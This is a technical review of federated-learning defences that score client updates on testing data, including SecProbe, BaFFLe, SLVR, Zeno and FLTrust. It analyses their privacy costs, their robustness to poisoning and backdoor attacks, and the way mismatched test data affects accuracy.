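The noise multiplies the output weights, so it disappears when the client works out how to adjust the first layer. Take a network with one attribute *x*, one first-layer weight *v* and one output weight *w*, so that the hidden value is *vx*. With noise N₁ and N₂, the part of the loss that depends on the weights is

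[ (1 − 2y)/4 × vx + N₁ ] × w + [ (vx)²/16 + N₂ ] × w².

Its derivative with respect to *v* is

(1 − 2y)/4 × xw + vx²w²/8,

which contains neither N₁ nor N₂. If *v*, *w* and *y* are all 1, the derivative is −0.094 for *x* = 0.5 and −0.105 for *x* = 0.6. Anyone who sees the first change to *v* and knows *y* can work out *x* exactly. Differential privacy would require both values of *x* to be able to produce the same change, so no finite ε describes this step.

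Recovering a record from a real upload would be much harder. The server receives only the combined effect of 100 steps on batches of 128 records, and after the first step the noisy output weights also affect the first layer's changes. But the formal guarantee does not cover the first layer, because the proof treats the hidden values as fixed, which they would be only if the first layer did not train on private data. The convolutional layers of the image networks have the same gap, as does the proposal by Zhao and colleagues to stack more hidden layers and calculate the sensitivity from the last one alone.

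*Adaptive Laplace Mechanism* (Phan, Wu and colleagues, 2017) deals with the first layer separately. It adds noise to the input features, so every later layer works with values that are already noisy, and it uses noise in the loss only to protect the labels. The paper also describes a more common method, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to the gradient for every parameter. Both methods cover every layer. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), each pair of clients shares a noise term that cancels when the server adds up their updates, and each client also adds noise of its own. The privacy guarantee holds even if a curious server colludes with some of the clients.

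### One guarantee for training records, another for test scores

SecProbe uses two privacy budgets. The noise in the loss, with budget ε₂, protects the records a client trains on. The random draw, with budget ε₁, protects the results of the *M* models on one example in the server's testing dataset. Zhao and colleagues state that SecProbe as a whole is max(ε₁, ε₂)-differentially private in each epoch (one full pass through the training data).

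Taking the maximum is valid when the two datasets have no records in common, but the combined figure is not very informative. Only ε₂ matters for a training record, because the server scores weights that already contain the noise, and only ε₁ matters for a test example. A record in both datasets has weaker protection than either budget alone would give, because the two budgets add up.

Unlike the random draw, the protection for training records doesn't rely on an honest server or honest clients. Zhao and colleagues consider the extreme case where all the clients but one collude. The colluding clients can subtract their own models from the average and recover the remaining client's weights. The noise that client added before uploading still protects its individual records, at least in the output layer.

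### The budget for a whole training run

The figure of ε₂ per epoch and the totals below assume that the client draws fresh noise for every batch. As printed, however, the client's algorithm perturbs the loss once, before the training loop begins. If a client reused the same noise, subtracting one batch's noisy coefficients from another's would cancel it.

Even then, the budgets for successive epochs add up, because each epoch reuses the same records. Zhao and colleagues do not give a total, but we can calculate one from their results. They measured how many rounds 60 clients needed to reach an error of 0.15 on census data, with 30 models in each average and ε = 1. A round of 100 steps on batches of 128 uses 12,800 records, or about 1.5 passes through a client's 8,333 records. The last column gives the number of passes for a client that takes part in every round.

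| Training steps per round | Rounds needed | Epochs per client |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 443 | 136 |
| 50 | 190 | 146 |
| 100 | 152 | 233 |
| 1,000 | 193 | 2,965 |

SecProbe's other experiments used 100 steps per round because that setting needed the fewest rounds. At ε = 1 per epoch, the total ε for a client that takes part in every round is about 230, so one record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e²³⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁰. For a client whose model reaches the server in only half the rounds, the total is about 117. Taking 20 steps per round would require almost three times as many rounds but reduce the total ε by about 40%.

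*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to differential privacy in machine learning, treats a total ε of up to 1 as strong protection and up to 10 as reasonable. Above 10, it considers the guarantee insufficient without other evidence, such as tests with real attacks. To keep the total at 10 over 233 epochs, a SecProbe client would need ε = 0.043 per epoch, which would raise the average noise on each coefficient from 840 to almost 20,000. The smallest budget at which Zhao and colleagues report nearly undiminished accuracy is 0.1 per epoch, which still adds up to about 23.

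The budget for the draw grows with rounds instead of epochs, so at ε₁ = 1 it reaches 152 in the same run.

### Census records and images

For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used 600,000 American census records to train and test models that predict a person's annual income from attributes such as age, education and working hours. They set aside 90,000 records for the final test and gave the server 10,000 as its testing dataset. They shuffled the other 500,000 and divided them among the clients. They also trained image classifiers on MNIST and SVHN.

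The experiments compared SecProbe with centralized training on all the data in one place, with each client training alone, and with two other private methods. One, DSSGD, adds noise to the gradients that clients share. The other, CSDP, hides whether a given client took part. When all the data was good, SecProbe did nearly as well as centralized training on all three datasets, and about as well as the other two private methods on the images. These experiments did not test the filter, because the server averaged every model it received.

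For income, Zhao and colleagues report the mean relative error. They took the logarithm of each income and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.15 does not mean that predictions were 15% off in dollars. Suppose $1 corresponds to 0 and $1 million to 1. An income of $50,000 is then 0.78, and a prediction 15% above that corresponds to about $250,000. A model that always predicts $50,000 would have an error below 0.1 for anyone earning between about $19,000 and $166,000. The real scale may differ, but a low error on it does not necessarily mean that the model has learned much. Comparing SecProbe with a constant guess would have shown whether it had, but they do not report that comparison.

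### Clients with noisy data

To imitate unreliable clients, Zhao and colleagues replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of a client's data with random numbers between 0 and 1. They did this to 30%, 50% or 70% of the clients, in groups of 30, 60 and 100. The server received models from half the clients in each round and averaged half of those. The other methods quickly lost accuracy as the noise increased, while SecProbe stayed almost as accurate as it was without unreliable clients.

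The filter can't be the whole explanation. With 60 clients, 70% of them unreliable, the server receives 30 models and combines 15 of them by averaging. On average, only nine of the 30 come from reliable clients, so even a perfect filter would have to let in about six from unreliable ones. Those six must therefore do little harm, presumably because at least 40% of these clients' data was genuine.

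The comparison with CSDP doesn't separate the effect of SecProbe's filter from the effect of its privacy noise, which the two methods add differently. CSDP gives every client the same chance of selection, and it lost accuracy. But SecProbe's printed formula also gives good and bad clients nearly equal chances, and CSDP's noise may have made it more sensitive to bad data.

### Clients that send random weights

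In a second experiment, between 10 and 50 of the 60 clients were malicious and sent random weights between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues chose that range because a server could easily spot and drop values in the tens or hundreds, although SecProbe has no step that does this. The server again averaged 15 of 30 models. The error fell quickly at first, then abruptly stopped falling. It was gradually higher with more malicious clients but stayed below 0.2.

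According to SecProbe's security analysis, it is "almost impossible" for fake parameters to affect the model significantly, but the discussion of the experiment suggests that one selected malicious client may be enough to disturb training. One likely reason is that random weights between 0 and 1 average 0.5 instead of zero, so their effects add up over 80 hidden units and push every prediction upwards.

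With 50 malicious clients, an average of only five of the 30 models come from honest clients, so at least ten of the 15 models being averaged consist of random numbers. A model made mostly of random numbers is unlikely to predict income well. The error is probably below 0.2 more because the scale gives even poor predictions a small error than because the filter works.

These attackers also didn't try to get a good score. Someone who knows that the server tests each model on ordinary examples would send one that does well on them but causes harm elsewhere, such as a model with a backdoor. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) reviewed 50 defences against poisoning and found that about 40% of the papers relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, which earlier work had shown to be weak. It recommends testing each defence against attacks designed for it. For SecProbe, the attacker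 would optimise a harmful model while keeping its test score high.

About half the papers in that review used IID data, which makes defence easier, and so did SecProbe's main experiments. Chen and colleagues criticise security tests that assume IID data and use only simple images. SecProbe does better than many on the second point because it also uses census records. But the server's 10,000 records were a random sample from the same census data as the clients' records, so honest clients had no reason to score badly, and a low score nearly always meant bad data. The exception was one experiment that removed some age groups from the server's data.

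## Taking testing data from clients: the privacy cost

SecProbe's server needs labelled records that resemble the clients' data, and the most direct way to get them is for each client to hand over a small sample. In the census experiment with 60 clients, a testing dataset of 10,000 records would have required 167 from each client, about 2% of its data. A dataset of 1,000 records, or 17 per client, may be enough, since the server can usually use it to measure the accuracy of a 90% accurate model to within two percentage points.

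The server can read the records that clients donate for testing in full. Neither the noise that clients add during training nor secure aggregation protects these records. The people in the sample lose all protection against the server and anyone who breaks into it, though most people's records stay with the clients. If a hospital donates its patients' records, for example, the patients may not have agreed to it. SecProbe's threat model also assumes a curious server, which makes the server a poor choice to hold raw records.

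A malicious client can also corrupt the testing dataset by donating mislabelled examples. Suppose ten clients donate 100 pictures each, and two of them donate only pictures of green cars labelled as birds. An honest model with 95% accuracy gets the 200 false examples wrong, so it scores 0.8 × 95% = 76%. A malicious model that has learned to call green cars birds is marked correct on all 200, so it needs only 70% accuracy on the honest examples to match that score. With 90% accuracy on them, it scores 92%, higher than every honest model.

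The server can prevent this by scoring each model separately on each donor's records and taking the median score, which two donors out of ten cannot change much. It should also leave out a client's own records when scoring that client's model, since the client may have trained on them.

### Records from clients who have left

Zhao and colleagues suggest that SecProbe's server could collect its testing data from participants "who have already been expired with no privacy concern", presumably meaning clients that have left the project. But a patient's diagnosis is just as private after the hospital leaves the project. Zhao and colleagues also cite the European regulation that lets people require a company to permanently "forget" their data, and people who leave a project seem especially likely to use that right.

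Former clients are also a poor source of test data. Nobody has left when training starts, so the server has nothing to test with in the first rounds. SecProbe lets a client leave once its model is accurate enough, so former clients' records will over-represent cases the model already handles well. The records also become outdated. SecProbe is designed for settings where some clients have bad data, so the server would need reliable records to find out which former clients had good data.

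The suggestion works if the former clients and the people in their records consent. But with that consent, the server has no reason to wait for a client to leave before taking its data.

### Sending the models to the data

The server can instead leave the records where they are and send models to the clients for testing. Lingchen Zhao and Qian Wang, who had worked on SecProbe, took this approach a year later. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, call it client-side cross-validation. In their example with 50 clients, a round has four steps:

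1. The server shuffles the 50 updates and averages them in groups of five, which gives ten sub-models.
2. It sends each sub-model to three randomly chosen clients that did not contribute to it. Each tester receives three sub-models, so ten testers are enough.
3. Each tester runs the sub-models on its own data and reports, for each class, whether the sub-model classifies it correctly. The answer is only yes or no.
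4. The server counts how many testers report a problem with each sub-model, and reduces that sub-model's weight in the global average accordingly.

If *r* of a sub-model's *e* testers report a problem, the server multiplies the sub-model by

c = max( v × [1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²], 0 ),

where *v* is the weight after one report. Zhao, Hu and colleagues set *v* to 0.5. With ten testers, the weight is 0.5 after one report, 0.47 after two, 0.38 after three, 0.22 after four and zero after five. The first report has a limited effect because it may be a mistake, and further reports reduce the weight faster and faster. With three testers, one report halves the weight and two remove the sub-model.

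The formula makes sense only when at least one tester reports the sub-model. With three testers and no reports, it gives a weight of zero, so an unreported sub-model would count for less than one with a report. The server presumably gives unreported sub-models full weight.

Averaging in small groups reduces traffic and makes a scaled-up attack easier to notice. To plant a backdoor in an average of 50 updates, a lone attacker has to multiply its update by about 50. In a group of five, an update that large is ten times too strong, and the sub-model starts to misclassify ordinary examples. If the attacker multiplies by five instead, the sub-model looks normal, but the final average dilutes the backdoor to a tenth of its intended strength.

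Zhao, Hu and colleagues used three datasets. On MNIST, the malicious clients labelled every 1 as a 5. On KDDCup, which contains 494,020 records of network connections in 23 classes, they labelled 2% of the examples as "Normal". On CIFAR-10, they labelled certain cars, such as green cars and cars with racing stripes, as birds.

In a test with ten sub-models, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded if nobody reported it. One report reduced the success rate to about 15%, and two reduced it to 10%. A milder penalty, with a weight of 0.75 after one report, did not stop the attack. These figures measure the penalty's effect after a report, so the protection also depends on how often honest testers notice an attack.

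Testers look for sub-models that are much less accurate than the current global model. This works only if the global model is already good, so Zhao, Hu and colleagues launched their attacks once it had reached 90% accuracy. They found that backdoors planted before then disappeared within 20 rounds anyway. They did not test backdoors that need an added trigger, such as a patch on an image, because they assume that an attacker cannot alter an honest client's inputs. That assumption fails where attackers can submit their own inputs, for example to a face-recognition system.

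On non-IID data, a tester without pictures of birds can't judge how well a sub-model recognises birds. Each client therefore tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, such as more than 100 pictures of cars, and the server chooses testers who together cover every class. The server also limits the number of sub-models to the number of clients who have the rarest class. If only five of the 50 clients had pictures of birds, the server would make five sub-models from ten updates each, and the penalty for one bad update would also fall on nine honest clients.

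Sending the sub-models to the ten testers adds a moderate amount of traffic, at 110 MB per round for the CIFAR-10 model (11 MB per tester) and 190 MB for the MNIST model (19 MB per tester).

### A vote on each new global model

Cross-validation requires a server that can see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by having clients test only the new global model. In each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen clients this model and about 20 earlier versions. Each client calculates how each class's error rate changed from one version to the next. If the latest change looks unlike the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server goes back to the previous version.

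When five votes were needed to reject a model, the clients caught every poisoned model on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided among 3,550 clients. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server ran the same test alone, using the 1% to 10% of the CIFAR-10 data it held, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

The difference remained when attackers adjusted their updates to pass the test on their own data. When the server tested alone, it missed a third of these attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data, while the clients missed 11% in one and none in the other two. These results support testing on clients' data, although ten votes would probably be more reliable than one even if the clients' data were no better than the server's.

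Rejecting whole rounds lets attackers stop training altogether by poisoning every round, as Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield*. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, about 67% of rounds include at least one malicious client. With secure aggregation, the server can't tell which client to exclude next time.

BaFFLe also uses more traffic per tester than cross-validation. Sending the earlier versions of the model adds about 200 MB for each selected client, though Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB.

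### Testers who lie

A malicious tester can approve a poisoned model or flag a clean one as poisoned. Zhao, Hu and colleagues ask for yes-or-no answers because a liar could otherwise inflate a poisoned model's weight by reporting a huge number of correct predictions. They also rely on choosing testers at random. With ten malicious clients among 100, they calculate only a 0.03% chance that all three testers of a poisoned sub-model are malicious. With 30 malicious clients, it would be about 2%.

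False accusations are easier, because when each sub-model has three testers, a single report halves its weight. A malicious client that tests three sub-models can halve the weight of 15 honest updates out of 50, and two such clients can remove any sub-model they both test.

In BaFFLe, rejecting a model has to take more votes than there are liars, or the liars could reject every clean model. But it can't take more votes than there are honest clients who will notice an attack. With three liars among ten voters, rejection must take at least four votes, so at least four of the seven honest voters must notice the attack. Andreina and colleagues estimate that three liars in ten is about the limit, because up to half of the honest clients may misjudge a carefully adjusted attack.

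In FLShield, Kabir and colleagues look for false reports by comparing what testers submit. Each tester reports how much a model changes the average loss for each class, and the server discards reports that don't fit with the rest. Two honest clients may disagree about a model's overall loss because one has mostly images of cats and the other mostly images of dogs, but they should roughly agree about its loss on cats. The server then ranks the models by their worst class and keeps the updates that went into the best half. This ranking helps against targeted attacks because an attack that raises the loss by 1.0 in only one of ten equally common classes raises the overall loss by just 0.1.

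### What testers see and what their reports reveal

Testers receive models they would not otherwise see. If the server sent out one client's model unchanged, a malicious tester could try to reconstruct that client's training examples. FLShield therefore blends each update with similar ones or averages whole clusters of updates. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the blended models and recovered nothing that resembled the clients' data, but their result covers only the attacks they tried.

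Zhao, Hu and colleagues also add random noise to the sub-models to hide whether a client took part. They found that noise with a variance below 0.003 had little effect on accuracy. If this is the variance for each parameter of a sub-model, the standard deviation is about 0.055. They limit the length of an update to 15, so one client in a group of ten can shift the average by up to 1.5, about 27 times that standard deviation. Someone who knew the other nine updates and had a good estimate of the tenth could easily check whether it was included. Hiding a client properly would take far more noise, especially in smaller groups, where each client has a larger share of the average.

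Averages from different rounds can also reveal individual clients. Suppose three clients' models are the numbers A, B and C, with A + B = 5 and B + C = 7 in one round, and A + C = 6 in the next. If the models barely change between rounds, A must be about (5 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 2. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) acknowledges this risk in its own method, where the server sees only the sums of overlapping groups of clients. The server tests each sum, compares the groups within and between rounds, and infers which clients are malicious.

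Detection was measured with the F1 score, which is 1 if the server flags every attacker and nobody else. With five attackers among 15 clients, the method that hides individual updates scored 0.98 on IID CIFAR-10 data, 0.84 on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and 0.91 on a set of skin-lesion images from several institutions. A simple comparison of individual updates scored 1.00, 0.57 and 0.89. Hiding individual updates therefore doesn't have to make detection worse. But the method still requires a testing dataset on the server, and it doesn't solve the problem of where that data comes from.

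BaFFLe's testers see only global models, which exposes less information. But they learn how the model changed in earlier rounds, including rounds they didn't take part in.

The reports reveal something about the testers' own data. In the non-IID version of cross-validation, each client tells the server which classes it has many examples of, which could reveal the diseases a clinic treats or the subjects of someone's photos. Zhao, Hu and colleagues assume a trusted server, so they do not protect this information. A vote in BaFFLe reveals much less because it is a single yes or no.

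Clients could hide even their votes with randomised response. But at ε = 1 per vote, the server would reject about 10% of clean models and accept about 3% of poisoned ones, even if ten honest clients all agreed before randomising and five votes were enough to reject a model.

### Testing on secret shares

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, hide the models, the test records and the scores by doing the testing on secret shares. Each client splits its update and a random sample of its training records into shares, and sends them to a small group of computers called nodes. Several organisations could run the nodes, or the clients could do so themselves. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round works as follows:

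1. For each client, the nodes choose a random committee of 21 clients, one more than twice the number of malicious clients.
2. They calculate the accuracy of the client's model on each committee member's records and subtract the accuracy of the previous global model.
3. They discard the five highest and five lowest of the 21 differences and average the other 11.
4. They keep the 90 clients with the best averages, and drop any whose update is much longer than the median.
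5. They add up the remaining updates and reveal only the total to the server.

Nobody learns a client's score directly, but the records leave the clients, and their privacy depends on most nodes being honest. In the three-node version that Choi and colleagues timed, two colluding nodes could reconstruct every record and every update. This is still better than donating records to a server, which can read them on its own.

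The total can also reveal more than intended. In the earlier example with three hospitals, A and B could still work out that the nodes had left out C. Choi and colleagues leave this problem aside and suggest adding differential privacy later.

Discarding the extreme scores protects against up to five liars on a committee, but a committee of 21 with an honest majority can include ten. This is unlikely to matter with ten malicious clients, because the chance that a malicious client's committee includes more than five of the others is about 0.3%. With 20 malicious clients, committees have 41 members and the nodes discard ten scores at each end, but the chance that a malicious client's committee includes more than ten of the others is about 9%. Taking the median would be safer, since a minority of liars cannot push it outside the range of the honest scores.

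Choi and colleagues tested the procedure against an attacker who knew all of it. They let malicious testers give every malicious model the highest score and every honest model the lowest. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds when ten of the 100 clients were malicious. The last column gives the best result among four simpler checks, which limit the length of each update or compare it with a reference update.

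| Dataset | SLVR | Best simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| SVHN | 83.6% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 29.1% |

With 20 malicious clients, SLVR still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds. None of the simpler checks measured a model's accuracy on labelled examples, although three of them used a public dataset of 10,000 examples to set their limits. The large gaps on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are therefore good evidence for testing models, but they don't show that clients' records are better for testing than public ones. The attacks were also designed to reduce overall accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors that leave it unchanged.

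Clients' records have a clearer advantage when the data changes over time. In another experiment, all 100 clients began with MNIST digits, and groups of 20 later switched to SVHN house numbers. The checks based on a fixed MNIST dataset either rejected every update from clients that had switched or lost much of their accuracy. SLVR adapted because its test records changed along with the clients' data. But Choi and colleagues turned off the limit on update length for this experiment, so the version that adapted had less protection than the one in the table.

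The main drawback is the running time. Choi and colleagues measured it with 10 and 20 clients, ten test records per client, and three nodes simulated on one laptop. They assumed that the nodes follow the protocol, which reduces the computation needed. With 20 clients and a fast local connection, the accuracy check took 20 seconds for a small network of 60,000 parameters and seven minutes for ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million. Over a simulated long-distance connection, it took about three minutes and 58 minutes, respectively.

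These times probably cover the check of a single client's model. Going from 10 to 20 clients raises the committee size from three to five, or 67%, and the times rose by 54% to 67%. Checking every client would have raised the number of tests from 30 to 100. With 100 clients and committees of 21, checking one ResNet-18 model would then take about half an hour on the local connection, and checking all of them about 50 hours per round. The nodes could run many of these checks in parallel, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more clients are still too demanding for the current version.

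## Using public or server-collected testing data: the accuracy cost

A server can test updates on data that doesn't come from its clients. Zhao and colleagues suggest public collections such as MNIST. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label a few examples, and note that Google has its own employees type on Gboard to collect data for next-word prediction. Neither source exposes clients' records, but the data may not resemble them. For example, Google employees probably write more about software than the average Gboard user.

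Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *MUDGUARD* that filters that use a testing dataset need data distributed like the clients' own, which they consider a violation of the clients' privacy. This violates privacy only if the server takes the data from clients. Data from other sources is less likely to match the clients' data, so how much accuracy is lost depends on how much mismatch the filter can tolerate.

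### Sampling error and mismatch

A model's score on a small testing dataset can differ from its true accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy is *p* and the server tests on *t* randomly drawn examples, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/t). For a model that is 90% accurate, this is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

The server can compare two models more precisely than this suggests because it tests both on the same examples. Suppose one model is 90% accurate, the other is 88% accurate, and exactly one of the two is right on 6% of examples. With 1,000 shared examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 examples, it would be about 1.4 points.

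A score can also be wrong because the testing data differs from the clients' data, and a larger testing dataset doesn't fix this. Suppose model A does slightly better on common cases and model B does much better on rare ones. If rare cases make up 20% of the clients' data but only 5% of the testing dataset, A can score higher on the test even though B is more accurate on the clients' data.

| Model | Common cases | Rare cases | Real mix (20% rare) | Testing dataset (5% rare) |
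|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 86.0% | 92.75% |
| B | 92% | 90% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

B is the better model by more than five points, but A scores higher on the testing dataset. This happens whenever rare cases make up less than about 7% of the dataset. If *r* is the share of rare cases, A's accuracy is 95 − 45*r* and B's is 92 − 2*r*, so the two are equal at *r* = 3/43.

More data of the same kind makes the server more likely to wrongly rank A first. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the server does so a little more than half the time with 100 examples and about 99% of the time with 10,000.

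The server can correct the ranking if it knows that 20% of real cases are rare. It scores the models separately on common and rare cases, then weights the two scores 80 to 20. With 1,000 examples it has about 50 rare ones, enough to tell 50% accuracy from 90%. But the server has to know which groups matter and how common they are, and it can't reweight a group that is missing from the dataset.

### SecProbe without some age groups

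Zhao and colleagues tested SecProbe when the server's testing dataset lacked some age groups. They rescaled age in the census data to between 0 and 1 and removed everyone at or below 0.25 or at or above 0.7 from the ordinary data, including the server's testing dataset. They gave some of the removed records to "special participants" and kept the rest for a final test. The special participants were either a single client or 10% or 20% of all clients.

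The shared model did much worse on the removed age groups than on everyone else, but it did better on them as the number of special clients rose. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a client with good but unfamiliar data can improve the model even if the server misjudges the client.

The filter may not have caused the poor result, because a model trained without a filter would probably also do badly on an age group whose records were all held by one client. To measure the filter's effect, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to repeat the test with a server that averaged every model, or with one whose testing dataset covered all ages.

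The proposed remedy is to accept more clients in each round, which makes it more likely that special clients are among them. The experiment did not test this remedy, because it varied the number of special clients, not the number of models accepted. The printed selection formula gives good and bad models nearly equal chances, so with that formula the remedy would change very little. If the server receives 30 models from 60 clients and averages 15 of them, a given client has about a 25% chance of inclusion and a weight of 1/15 when included. If the server averages all 30, the chance is 50% and the weight is 1/30. The client's average weight is 1/60 in both cases.

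Accepting more clients would help if SecProbe could better distinguish special clients from attackers, but it would also admit attackers. Suppose 24 of the 30 models come from ordinary clients, three from special clients and three from attackers, and the special clients and attackers have the six lowest scores. A server that averages the best 15 models leaves out all six. If the attackers score slightly higher than the special clients, the server has to accept all three attackers before it accepts any special client. One attacker is enough to take over SecProbe's average. Zhao and colleagues recommend adjusting the number of accepted models to exclude as many malicious clients as possible, which means accepting fewer models.

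Adding some records from the missing age groups to the testing dataset would avoid this conflict, if the server knew that they were missing.

### Zeno: does the update reduce the loss?

SecProbe measures the accuracy of each client's whole model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, instead estimate how much each update would improve the current model. If *x* is the current model, *u* an update, γ the learning rate and L the average loss on a few test examples, the score is

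L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖².

The first two terms give the reduction in loss, and the last penalises large updates. The server averages the updates with the highest scores and leaves out at least as many updates as there are faulty clients.

Suppose the loss is 0.50 and an honest update of length 2 would lower it to 0.46. With ρ = 0.0005, the value used in the experiments, the honest update scores 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.038. The loss cannot fall below zero, so no update can reduce it by more than 0.50, and any update longer than about 30 scores lower than the honest one. An attacker therefore can't use an enormous update to dominate the average, which is possible in SecProbe.

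Zeno doesn't need an honest majority. In CIFAR-10 tests with 12 of 20 clients faulty, it was the only rule that made progress every time. Krum can be set to tolerate at most eight faulty clients out of 20.

The server draws new test examples in every round, after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those examples. Xie and colleagues used only four examples per round, and training still worked with one. They also prove a convergence bound that does not depend on how noisy the scores are. However, their proof assumes that the selected updates are independent of the test examples, even though the server selects updates for doing well on those examples.

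This matters for an update that does a lot of harm in a few cases. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 1 on 90% of examples and raises it by 20 on the other 10%, for an average increase of 1.1. It appears helpful 90% of the time when tested on one example, 66% of the time with four, and about 2% of the time with 100. The test with a single example used flipped labels, which do harm across all classes and are easier to detect.

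The proof also assumes that the test examples have the same distribution as all the training data combined. Zeno therefore tolerates at least some sampling error, but not test data from a different distribution. When Xie and colleagues gave each client different data, they let the server keep the entire training dataset. A company that divides its own data among many computers can do this, but a federated-learning server can't.

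### FLTrust: does the update agree with the server's?

In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust, the server computes an update g₀ by training the current model on its own small dataset, as a client would. It gives client *i*'s update gᵢ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales the clients' updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

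For example, suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). One client sends (3, 4), another sends (4, −3) and an attacker sends (−100, 0).

| Client's update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (4, −3) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−100, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted average is about (0.71, 0). The attacker has no effect on it, and even an attacker with a high trust score couldn't make it longer than the server's own update.

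The same calculation shows what can happen when the server's data doesn't match a client's. Suppose the first parameter matters for common cases and the second for rare ones. A server with no rare cases might compute the update (1, 0), while a client with only rare cases might send (0, 1). The angle between the updates is 90°, so the client's trust score is zero and the server ignores its update.

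Cao and colleagues leave the server's update out of the average because the server's dataset, usually 100 examples, is too small to represent the clients' data. On non-IID MNIST, including the server's update with a trust score of 1 raised the error from 5% to 7% without attackers, and from 6% to 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust. Training on the server's data alone gave an error of 21%. A dataset can therefore be good enough to judge updates but far too small to train a good model.

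With 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without attackers, on all six datasets tested. On CIFAR-10, it withstood the attack designed for it even when 60% of clients were malicious. Rules that rely on an honest majority can't guarantee protection at that level. Increasing the server's dataset from 100 to 500 examples helped only slightly.

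The evidence for 100 examples is experimental, because Cao and colleagues' mathematical guarantee is of little use for datasets this small. The guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and data from the same distribution as the clients'. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size but grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters and 100 examples, the relevant factor is about 190 times the noise in a single direction.

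The mismatch tests increased the share of the server's 100 examples that came from one class. The table gives the final model's accuracy, and in the attack rows 20% of clients are malicious. The datasets have ten classes, so a 10% share means no mismatch and 10% accuracy is no better than guessing.

| Largest class's share | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% |
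| MNIST, attack designed for FLTrust | 94% | 92% | 87% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82% | 82% | 79% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | 80% | 73% | 32% | 10% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate imbalance, but a larger one made it vulnerable to attack before noticeably reducing ordinary accuracy. A server that monitors only ordinary accuracy could miss this vulnerability.

This experiment doesn't fully separate mismatch from sampling error. When one class supplies 80 of the 100 examples, the other nine classes have only about two each. Repeating the test with 1,000 examples in the same proportions would give them about 22 each and show how much of the accuracy loss came from having so few examples. The server's images also came from the same collection as the clients' images, so the test doesn't measure the effect of using photos from a different kind of camera.

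### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later tests confirm that the dataset can be small, but their results differ on how much mismatch is safe. *XFED* (2026) measured FLTrust's accuracy without attackers on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. Accuracy was 73.9% when the largest class made up 10% of the server's data, and it fell to 71.5%, 68.5%, 61.9% and 60.2% as that share rose to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse on CIFAR-10, but there was no safe range, since even a 30% share lowered accuracy by more than two points.

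*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a filter that relies on a trusted dataset, with 60% of clients flipping their labels. The model reached 91.3% accuracy with 1,500 trusted images and 89.4% with 100. Training on the trusted images alone gave 60.9% and 28.7%, respectively. The filter also tolerated moderate changes in the images' appearance, a kind of mismatch that Cao and colleagues didn't test. But these conditions are favourable, because the clients' data was IID and label flipping is a simple attack.

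Errors in the server's dataset can also matter. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes BR-DRAG, which also compares clients' updates with the server's. The tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, used 2,000 to 6,000 server examples, corrupted up to 10% of a set of 3,000, and removed three classes. Corrupted examples slowed learning because they changed the server's reference direction. With 5% of the server's examples corrupted, BR-DRAG was still about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data.

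BR-DRAG keeps the part of each client's update that aligns with the server's, instead of scaling or rejecting the whole update. This compensates for some mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data. But if the server's data is missing a class, what a client has learned about that class is likely to align least with the server's update.

Another approach uses several reference points. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) divides clients into groups with similar data and calculates trust scores within each group on a nearby computer called a fog node. On CIFAR-10, this improved on FLTrust by more than 50% under attacks designed for Krum and for the trimmed mean. However, the operator has to know which clients have similar data and, presumably, find trusted data for each group.

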